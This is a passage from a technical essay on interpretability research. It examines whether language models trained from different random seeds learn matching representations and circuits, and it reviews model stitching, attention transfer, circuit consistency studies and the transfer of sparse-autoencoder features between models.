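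Separately trained models don't share coordinates in this way, so when two models can be stitched together without a map between their coordinates, they probably share a training history. Such results are not evidence that independent training runs converge.

### Seeds of one language model

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) may be the closest existing work to the missing study. It compares nine separately trained seeds of Pythia-70M through rotations, using seed 1 as the reference. It also examines a two-layer transformer in which two heads are almost unused, since removing either changes the loss by less than 0.0001. These heads account for a substantial part of the difference in weights between seeds, but almost none of the difference in outputs. Unused heads like these would lower average head stability without raising the stitching penalty.

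Baek and colleagues compared small networks without attention, trained from different random starts to learn the relationships in the Kennedy family tree. When trained to recognise descendants, each network placed the family members in a similar cone-shaped pattern. After a nearly affine transformation, the same hand-made rule for reading these positions worked almost perfectly across different runs. A language model has far more to learn than one family tree, so this result only hints at how language models trained from different seeds might compare.

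The models needed for a proper test already exist in the collection that Fehlauer and colleagues used. At 410 million parameters, excluding the two runs with loss spikes leaves eight, or 56 ordered pairs. Each model has 24 blocks, so each pair can be joined at 23 places, and the full experiment needs 1,288 maps of each kind. Direct matching finds each map by solving a system with about a thousand unknowns per output coordinate, which takes little compute. One could then improve the maps by task-loss matching and compare rotations with affine maps at every depth.

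The resulting curve would help to interpret the low stability of middle-layer heads. If the penalty were highest in the middle layers even with well-fitted affine maps, heads there would probably be writing different information to the residual stream in each run. If the curve were low and flat, different heads in each run could be producing information that either model's upper layers can use.

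## How a stitched model can mislead, and the controls that show it

A low stitching penalty shows that the upper layers of run B can use run A's residual stream after a simple map. It doesn't show that the two runs have similar attention heads or neurons. Stitching doesn't compare these, because the stitched model uses only A's layers below the join and only B's above it.

Stitching can miss differences between individual heads. In the earlier example, where two runs divide the same attention differently among their heads, the runs would stitch together without a map or any penalty, even though no head in one closely matches a head in the other.

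Stitching can also mislead researchers about the residual stream, because the fitted map may get good results from the upper layers in a way the intact model never uses. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

### Swapping attention patterns between models

A more direct test of attention would be to run one model with the other's patterns. Both models read the same text. At a chosen layer, each head of run $n$ then uses the pattern of its best match in run $m$, and everything else in run $n$ stays as it was:

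$$h(x)_i=W_O^{n}\sum_j A^{m}_{ij}\,W_V^{n}\,x^{n}_j.$$

The result is the increase in run $n$'s loss. Unlike stitching, this needs no map between the residual streams.

The swap could give a very different result from cosine similarity. Suppose two heads both put 90% of their attention on the first token and the other 10% on different tokens. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. But if run $n$'s head writes almost nothing from the first token, nearly all of its output comes from the other 10%, and the swap changes that part. Two heads may also attend to different tokens from which run $n$'s head would write the same vector. Their cosine similarity is then 0, but the swap leaves the head's output unchanged.

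This test also needs a baseline to show how much damage any wrong pattern does. One could give the head a pattern from another head in its own layer, or the pattern from run $m$ for a different text of the same length.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment, called attention transfer. The teacher was a 24-layer vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs. The student started with random weights and was trained to classify ImageNet pictures. In attention copy, the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies all the attention patterns the student uses. In attention distillation, the student computes its own patterns and is also trained to match them to the teacher's.

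| Source of the patterns | Accuracy with attention copy | Accuracy with attention distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained teacher | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Untrained teacher | 72.7% | 76.3% |

Training the same network from scratch gave 83.0%, and fine-tuning all the teacher's weights gave 85.7%. The attention patterns alone therefore recovered the full benefit of pre-training. Most of that benefit came from the middle and upper layers, since copying the last 15 of the 24 layers worked about as well as copying them all.

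Training a student with another model's attention patterns doesn't show that two finished models could exchange patterns, because the student learns all its other weights around the patterns it receives. It can adapt even to patterns from an untrained network, with which it reaches 72.7%.

The experiment suggests that models can share attention patterns without sharing activations. Li, Tian and colleagues used CKA to compare their students with the fine-tuned teacher, and found the students about as dissimilar to it as a network trained from scratch. The comparison is slightly indirect because the attention patterns came from the teacher before fine-tuning.

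Attention transfer also fails for some teachers. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Students of seven families did better than a network trained from scratch, but students of the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Transfer from a DINOv2 teacher hurt performance whichever layers were used.

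They trace the failures to differences in design. For example, DINOv2 scales the outputs of its sub-layers by learned multipliers, which the standard student lacks. Adding each teacher's components to the student, randomly initialized, reversed the failure in all four families, although these components alone made training from scratch worse. Seeds of one model share a design, so this problem wouldn't arise between them, but the result shows that a pattern's usefulness depends on the rest of the model.

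### Distant layers that stitch well

If stitching measured whether two layers do the same job, each layer should stitch best to its counterpart and badly to distant layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching* on 16 small ResNet designs with 10 to 18 layers. They trained a network of each design on CIFAR-10, then used task-loss matching to stitch each block of each network to every block of the others.

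Accuracy was high whenever the sender (the network that supplies the lower layers) stopped at or beyond the relative depth where the receiver took over. So a late layer could replace almost any earlier one. Baek and colleagues joined a layer two thirds of the way up one Pythia model to a layer near the bottom of another, which fits this pattern.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. Later layers may still contain all the information the receiver needs, which for ten-way classification is little more than the class. Or the map may be "hacking" the receiver, feeding it unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the receiver's own. The distances were usually larger than under direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

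In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The transformers had 12 blocks, three heads per block and a width of 192. They used affine stitching layers and always started task-loss matching from the direct-matching solution.

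They then checked how often each measure scores a layer as most similar to the right partner, which is the layer itself within one network and the layer at the same position when comparing two networks.

| Measure | Within a ResNet | Within a transformer | Between ResNets | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitched accuracy, task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
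| Stitched accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Distance between activations, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Under task-loss matching, three quarters of the transformer blocks stitched better to some other block of the same network than to themselves. This result may overstate the problem, because the test considers only which layer scores highest. If a block keeps 99.8% of the accuracy when joined to itself and 99.9% when joined to its neighbour, the measure fails the test even though the scores hardly differ. The more serious problem is that very distant layers in the ResNets could score as high as a layer joined to itself.

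Direct matching passes the test within a network, but between transformers its stitched accuracy is barely better than that of a random choice. If language models behave similarly, a low penalty at matching depths won't show that those depths correspond.

Direct matching did well on an easier test. Balogh and Jelasity measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could sort images using each block's activations. They checked whether blocks whose accuracy differed more from that of a reference block also received lower similarity scores. For transformers on three image collections, the rank correlation was 0.89 to 0.92 for stitched accuracy under direct matching and 0.86 to 0.88 for CKA. So direct matching distinguishes broadly similar layers from dissimilar ones, even if it can't identify the exact counterpart.

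### Activations the upper layers never saw in training

The upper layers of a network normally receive only a small fraction of the possible activation vectors. They still produce an output for any other vector, and some of those outputs will be correct by accident. Suppose the upper layers of an image classifier normally receive vectors near (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and choose whichever coordinate is larger. A map that produces (50, −20) for cats and (−20, 50) for dogs gives perfect accuracy, even though these vectors are far from the normal ones.

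Task-loss matching doesn't penalise such a map, because the loss depends only on the final answer. Direct matching penalises distance from the receiver's own activations, so it would fit the map to produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the map can't get close to those values, stitched accuracy usually drops, as it should.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector network for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. The detector computes a score from its class outputs $z_k$,

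$$E=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and they trained it to give the two kinds of activation different scores. They then applied it to the stitched activations and measured how well the score separated these from normal ones, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

With task-loss matching, the detector often separated stitched activations from normal ones nearly perfectly, even when the stitched model was accurate. In the transformers, it did so even for many joins between corresponding blocks. Some layers joined to themselves also had abnormal activations after training, although the map had started as the identity. With direct matching, the detector couldn't distinguish the activations from normal ones in the joins that worked well.

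Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself using a map that started as the identity, which gives a CKA of 1. They then trained the map to minimize the usual loss plus the CKA. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, which shows how much distortion the upper layers can tolerate.

Both sets of activations come from the same network, so the drop in CKA can't reflect a difference in what two networks learned. Good stitched accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the upper layers receive anything like their usual input.

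There also isn't always a single correct map between two networks. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted several maps between the same two Tiny-10 networks by task-loss matching from different random starts, and kept those with at least 80% relative accuracy. A weighted average of two good maps worked about as well as either one at most layers, but not in the first three, so the good maps there were not just small variations on one solution.

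### Stitching models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a stitched model can succeed even when its two halves have learned to use completely different information. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise plain coloured squares and another to read grey handwritten digits. They then fed coloured squares to the first network and trained a map from it into the second, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched model was 100% accurate at every join, higher than the 99.0% the digit network scored on its own task.

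They also tested stitching without a sender, using examples made by adding noise to ten random vectors, one for each class. With a suitable map, the digit network classified these examples perfectly. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also did so when the join came after its third block, but its accuracy stayed below 5% at the two earliest joins.

In another test, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the map to give every digit the label of the next one, such as labeling a 7 as an 8. Stitching worked well here too, especially in later layers. They conclude that it succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, which the map only has to assign to the receiver's classes. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters.

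These experiments trained the map on new labels, which a comparison between seeds would not do. Stitching should also be less likely to mislead with language models, because predicting the next token involves tens of thousands of possible answers that depend on context, and a linear map can't succeed just by matching up ten clusters. But the map between Pythia and RWKV worked much better on the kind of text used to fit it than on Wikipedia, so maps between language models can still depend on the fitting data.

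Direct matching doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and another on the ordinary images. Every fitting method, including direct matching, gave high similarity between the two networks' deep layers.

They solve this by changing the images used to fit the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's lower layers produce nearly the same activations as for the original. They fit the map on these altered images, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and test the result on normal images. If the receiver relies on details that the sender discards, it responds differently to the altered image than to the original, so the map learns the wrong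 targets and does badly on the test.

With this change, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds also agreed less than a network joined to itself, which suggests that even networks that differ only in their seed ignore somewhat different details. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for two sizes of vision transformer. They acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check the method against. Applying the method to language models would mean adjusting token embeddings instead of pixels, and the adjusted embeddings might not correspond to any real text.

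### What the defence of stitching establishes

Bansal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the map might learn the task by itself. They first reply that the map has very little capacity, because it is a single linear layer. This layer can usually be merged into a neighbouring one, so the stitched model is no more complex than the originals.

They also stitched untrained lower layers to trained upper ones. The penalty was high, particularly for joins at later layers, so the map couldn't make up for the lack of trained lower layers. Hernandez and colleagues found the same with their random networks, except for some joins between two early layers or two late ones. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning by the map.

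The random-network control is good evidence against the claim that the map can solve the task from any input. It doesn't rule out hacking, because Hernandez and colleagues found that distant layers stitched well even though random networks mostly failed. An untrained network scrambles the classes in a way a linear map can't undo, but a trained network has already separated them, so the map only has to pass them on in some form that triggers the right answers.

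Bansal and colleagues also tested senders trained with some or all of the labels randomized. The first half of the layers worked as well as those of a normal network when half the labels were random, but not when all of them were. So early layers can have a low penalty even when the networks were trained quite differently.

### Controls for a study of seeds

A stitching study of language-model seeds could catch most of these errors by adding the following controls at each depth.

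| Control | False conclusion it can catch |
|---|---|
| Use untrained lower layers | A low penalty comes from what the lower layers learned |
| Stitch a model to itself | A high penalty means that the runs differ |
| Join mismatched depths | A low penalty means that layers at the same depth correspond |
| Swap which run is on top | One run's lower layers are better than the other's |
| Use both fitting methods | The upper layers receive their usual kind of input |
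| Limit the rank of the map | The runs share most of what is in their streams |

The untrained control matters most when comparing depths, because at some depths even an untrained lower half can be joined with little penalty. In the invented example from the previous part, the penalty was 0.05 nats after block 2 and 0.20 after block 6. Suppose untrained lower layers give 0.10 and 2.00 at the same depths. Training the lower layers then removes half of the possible penalty at block 2 and 90% of it at block 6, so the middle layers no longer look like the worst match.

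Stitching a model to itself can reveal a map that fits poorly, and also one that improves the model by doing more than aligning activations. Smith and colleagues improved a network's accuracy this way, so their map did more than align activations. In a language model, the map could similarly adapt the model to the text used to fit the map, which would hide part of the penalty for stitching together models trained from different seeds. Subtracting the upper model's self-stitching penalty would correct for much of this.

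Testing mismatched depths requires stitching every layer of one model to every layer of the other, just as a grid of CKA scores compares every pair of layers. If the penalty were low whenever the sending layer is deeper than the receiving layer, that would repeat the result of Hernandez and colleagues, and low penalties at matching depths would then be weak evidence of convergence.

Swapping the two runs helps avoid overinterpreting a negative penalty. Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which each network's lower layers appeared to improve the other network at some joins. The two sets of lower layers can't each be better than the other, so at least part of the gain must come from the map.

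If both fitting methods give a low penalty, the upper layers are probably receiving something close to their normal input. If only task-loss matching does, the map may be lowering the loss by giving the receiver abnormal inputs, or direct matching may be fitting directions the receiver doesn't need. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a compromise, which fits the map so that activations at the join and in all later layers except the output stay close to those of the intact receiver. In most of their tests, this gave higher agreement than direct matching.

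Limiting the map's rank means letting only $k$ independent directions through. For direct matching, the best such map has a simple formula. If $W$ is the full least-squares map and $V_k$ holds the $k$ strongest right singular vectors of $XW$, it is

$$W_k=WV_kV_k^{\top}.$$

Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-loss matching gave better accuracy than direct matching on Tiny-10 at ranks 4, 8 and 16. The directions that vary most are therefore not always the ones the receiver needs. For language models, one could plot the penalty against $k$ with both methods. If 16 of 768 directions were enough for a low penalty, that would be evidence that the runs share those 16 directions, but the rest of the stream could still differ.

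## Using the results when interpreting a model

Researchers usually find a circuit (a small set of heads and neurons that carries out a task) or a feature direction (a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of the text) in one model. That can be enough for someone who monitors a single deployed model, because they need to know how that model works, whether or not another training run would have produced the same parts. Trott calls the aim of understanding a particular model idiographic, and the aim of finding out what is true of models in general nomothetic.

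General claims need evidence from other training runs. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on disease data. If a circuit appears in one run but not in the next, it's a poor guide to how the disease works, even if it explains the first model well.

### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In a 2020 essay quoted by Trott, Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that are particularly important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over between models and others don't.

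The strong form of the hypothesis is that separate runs learn the same specific features and circuits, while the weak form is that they learn the same general algorithm but differ in the details. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that the weak form held in small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that every network in their study used the same algorithm but built it on mathematical representations that varied with the seed.

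Modular addition shows how this can happen. To add numbers modulo 53, a network can place them around a circle so that adding 1 becomes a turn of $k/53$ of a full circle. Any whole number $k$ from 1 to 26 works, and larger values give the same turns in the opposite direction. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers on this task from different seeds. All three learned such rotations, but with different values of $k$. After long training with weight decay, the models used nearly all 26 values, which should make the runs more alike.

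Researchers don't use the two terms consistently. Chen and colleagues count successful stitching as support for weak universality, although a stitch can succeed between models that use different algorithms. It's clearer to specify in what respect two components correspond, and Trott proposes five:

| Axis | Two components correspond if they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, wherever they are | Both copy a name from earlier in the text |
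| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | have the same absolute or relative depth | Both are halfway up the model |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way | Both read the output of a previous-token head |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | Both write in the same direction |

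Trott considers only the functional axis necessary for calling two circuits the same, but matches on the other axes strengthen the case. Induction heads match well across training runs on the first four axes. Trott's own measurements of previous-token heads cover only timing and position, because they show what the heads attend to, not what the heads contribute to predictions. Comparing seeds on the configurational axis is meaningful only after aligning their residual streams.

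### Circuits whose heads change

The best evidence that a circuit can persist after its attention heads change comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, using four simple tasks. In one of these, which Xu also used, the model has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. For each model and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

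In the 160-million-parameter model, individual attention heads changed function during training. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in layer 5 stopped helping to continue sequences, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance hardly changed. Anyone using one of those heads to monitor the model would have needed to find the head that replaced it.

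The algorithm for the name task stayed the same. It has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. A second group uses this information to direct later heads away from the repeated name.
3. A third group copies the other name to the output or makes the repeated one less likely.

For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed and was also high in the larger models. Some details differed. For example, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, one of the two types that the other sizes used for the first step.

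These results come from comparing checkpoints and model sizes, not seeds. The tasks were also easy enough for small models to solve, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

There is less evidence from comparing seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares a small model trained from four seeds by mapping how its heads respond to different patterns of tokens. The maps had the same overall shape, and the curves for induction patterns looked much alike. However, this comparison is largely visual and doesn't test whether the trained models share a circuit.

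*Polymorphism Is Rotation* includes a stricter test on a two-layer transformer that checks whether brackets match. Five seeds shared their input and output weights and behaved almost identically. The test removed each of ten components in one seed, measured how much the loss changed, and used those numbers to predict the changes in the other four seeds after aligning the models. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69. With ten components, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be distinguished from chance, so this is weak evidence that the same components matter equally in each run.

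### Looking for shared subspaces instead of shared heads

Schiffman leaves out the heads altogether and looks for the few directions in the activations that a task depends on. Let the rows of $H$ be a layer's centered activations for a set of inputs, and let the rows of $J$ be the derivatives of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The decomposition

$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

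ranks directions by how much they vary and how strongly they affect the output. The strongest $r$ of them, mapped back into activation space as the span of $H^{\top}U_r$, form what Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. The core should be sufficient, so that the model still does the task when only the core remains. It should also be necessary, so that performance falls to near chance without it.

Three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds, learned to predict a random sequence with four possible states. Each had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional activations. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after a fitted linear map. Neither result is surprising. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of this space would overlap by only about 3/64, or 5%. And any model that distinguishes four states needs three dimensions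 to do so, so the cores could hardly have held different information.

Schiffman's experiment on the name task is more informative. It covers six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and finds two cores in each. One is at the repeated name, 25% to 50% of the way up the model, and the other is at the last token, 72% to 88% of the way up. Together they have 16 to 143 dimensions. Any model that solves the task must somehow represent which name is repeated, so finding cores isn't by itself strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

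The link between the two cores is better evidence. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the later core from the earlier one, then tested it by swapping in the earlier core from a sentence in which the other name repeats. A model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change in the later core, and a matrix from another model explained 60%. When the alignment between the models was shuffled, the other model's matrix explained none of the change. So the models seem to share part of the computation between the middle and upper layers, although this experiment doesn't show which heads carry it out. Also, no two of the six models differ only in their random seed.

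### How much circuits vary within one model

Before concluding that two seeds have different circuits, a researcher needs to know how much the search results vary between repeats. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues showing that EAP-IG, the search method that Tigges and colleagues used, can return substantially different circuits when repeated with the same data. Much of this variation may be avoidable. The method in *Certified Circuits* leaves out components whose inclusion is uncertain, and on image classification its circuits overlapped by 97% on average between repeats.

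Changing the wording of a task can also change which circuit is found. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for several versions of the same task in the same model, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. A circuit from one version often failed on another. In some cases neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which suggests that the model had more than one mechanism for what looked like a single task. Researchers who used different prompts for each seed could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a difference between runs.

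### Moving features, probes and steering vectors

Researchers often find feature directions with sparse autoencoders, in which only a few of many features are active at once. For a residual-stream vector $h$, the autoencoder computes the feature activations $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ as

$$f=\sigma(hW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat h=fW_d+b_d.$$

Each column of $W_e$ detects a feature, and the matching row of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

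Chen and colleagues used their affine stitches to move such autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one. They mapped the larger model's vector down, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. If $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, this is the same as using a new autoencoder with the weights

$$W_e'=P_\downarrow W_e,\qquad W_d'=W_dP_\uparrow.$$

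Directions used to detect something in the residual stream and directions used to write something to it need different maps between models. Suppose the larger model's vectors are the same as the smaller model's but twice as long. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates then needs weights half as large to give the same output. A steering vector, which researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour, must be twice as long. If the map is a rotation, however, the same map works for both kinds of direction.

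| What moved | Benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, used as it is (Gemma-2) | Better than a random one | Up to 42% of the variance unexplained |
| Autoencoder, as a starting point for training (Pythia) | About 30–50% less compute to reach roughly 90% explained variance | Not worth the cost of the stitch for small autoencoders |
| Probe on the whole vector (Pythia) | About as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model | Little on average over eight datasets |
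| Probe on a few autoencoder features (Pythia) | Usually better than random without retraining | Needed retraining to come close to full accuracy |
| Steering vector for the language of the reply (Gemma-2) | More replies in the intended language | Worked well for some languages and poorly for others |

Steering vectors worked better for more common languages, while vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker effects. Chen and colleagues also found that features that responded to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models, while features that depended on meaning tended to carry over either very well or very badly. A feature can also gain a role in its new model. One that made a head in GPT-2 small attend less did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but also made another head there attend more.

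These models differ in size, which limits how well anything can transfer between them, because the autoencoder from the smaller model can use only as many independent directions as that model's residual stream has. This limit wouldn't apply between models that differ only in their random seed, but the mixed results for meaning-based features are still a reason to check each feature individually.

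### Whether seeds share features up to a rotation

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, has tested feature transfer between seeds. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) and the preprint it is based on, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, report that nine seeds of Pythia-70M share their features up to a random rotation. Neither has been peer reviewed, but the code is public and McCann asks readers to check the claims.

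McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed's residual stream and applied it to the others. Without alignment, the reconstructions from the second block upwards were worse than predicting the average vector. McCann then fitted one rotation per pair of seeds and layer, using the direct matching method described earlier for stitching. After this alignment, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, with the best results in the middle layers.

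The first result is expected, because the autoencoder reads coordinates that are arbitrary in each run. The second is much weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In a control on McCann's own bracket-matching model, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98% to 99% for real activations from another seed after rotation. A high score therefore mostly shows that the two streams vary along corresponding directions.

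McCann's comparison of individual features is a better test. McCann sends both seeds' activations through the same autoencoder and measures how well each feature's activations agree. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 without the rotation to 0.25–0.44 with it, depending on the layer. Even with the rotation, only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, so most features fell short in nearly every layer. Either the seeds differ in those features, or a rotation is too simple a map to align them.

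Another of McCann's numbers is hard to reconcile with the main claim. When each seed had its own autoencoder, the best-matching output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 without any alignment. If the streams differed by a random rotation, that figure should be only about 0.16, the expected best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions barely moved, since the training set had only about 65,000 tokens.

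The evidence that the rotations are completely random is also weaker than it looks. McCann shows that each rotation changes the vectors as much as a random one would, and that its eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle. But a map that shifts every coordinate along by one place also has both properties. McCann separately rules out a simple reordering of the coordinates, but not other structured maps. Transferring a feature, though, only requires that the rotation can be found.

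The post recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in a model trained from another seed, but lists the benefit as an untested prediction. The published experiments used unrotated vectors, which changed the other seeds' outputs more than the original seed's. The larger change could just mean that the vectors disrupted those models.

Published comparisons of training seeds are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, since probes worked about equally well across Pythia seeds but few individual neurons matched. McCann found a much larger share of matching features than the neuron study found of universal neurons, but these shares can't be compared directly because the neuron study corrected for chance matches and McCann fitted a rotation first.

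A fairer test would be to train a separate autoencoder on each seed, rotate one set of features onto the other and match them. The test would also need to compare two autoencoders trained on the same seed to set a ceiling for the match, since some of the mismatch between seeds may come from the autoencoders.

### Illustration: a circuit in layer 6 of 12

In an invented example, a researcher studies seed 1 of Pythia-160M, which has 12 blocks, and finds a head in layer 6 that attends from a repeated name to its first occurrence. Removing this head lowers accuracy on the name task by 20 percentage points. The researcher also finds a direction in the residual stream after layer 6 that marks a name as repeated. The nine other seeds are public, and the right way to compare them with seed 1 depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the head and the direction.

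| Claim about the other seeds | Comparison to run | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They use the same kind of head for the task | Find such heads in any layer by their behaviour, remove them, and compare with removing random heads from the same layers | A seed does the task, but removing these heads costs no more than removing random ones |
| The head is in layer 6 | Record the layer of the most important such head | The head is often in other layers |
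| The same individual head recurs | Compare its attention pattern with its best match in each seed and with its best match among the other heads of its own layer | The match in other seeds is no better than the match within its own layer |
| The upper layers can use the same information | Stitch the seeds after layer 6 in both directions, with the controls for stitching | The penalty is nearly as high as with untrained lower layers |
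| The direction has the same meaning | Fit a map on ordinary text, then use the mapped direction as a probe and as a steering vector | It works no better than a random direction of the same length |

The researcher should first repeat the search in seed 1 with reworded prompts, to see how much rewording alone changes the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the name task has backup heads, which compensate when the main ones are removed. If removing one head has no effect, the researcher should therefore remove the likely backups as well before concluding that the seed works differently.

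The number of seeds limits how general the conclusion can be. A single clear exception disproves a claim about every seed, but no number of successes can prove it. If all $n$ of the other seeds have the circuit, then with 95% confidence the share of seeds without it is at most

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every other seed tested gives the same result, the share of all seeds that would give the opposite result could still be as high as 53% with the four other seeds of GPT-2 small, 28% with the nine of Pythia-160M and 12% with the 24 of the MultiBERTs (95% upper confidence limits). Eight successes out of nine would be reasonable evidence that most seeds have the circuit. If half of all seeds had it, eight or more successes would occur only 2% of the time, and seven or more 9% of the time.

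All nine seeds might have a head that does this job, in layer 5 in three seeds, layer 6 in four and layer 7 in two. The researcher could then claim that most seeds of this model use such a head, but not that it belongs in layer 6. "Somewhere in layers 5 to 7" would fit the results, but the researcher would have chosen that range after seeing them, so it would need testing on new seeds. The five GPT-2 small runs also have 12 blocks, but they differ from Pythia in design and training text, so the range might still be right for Pythia even if the head were in other layers in those runs.
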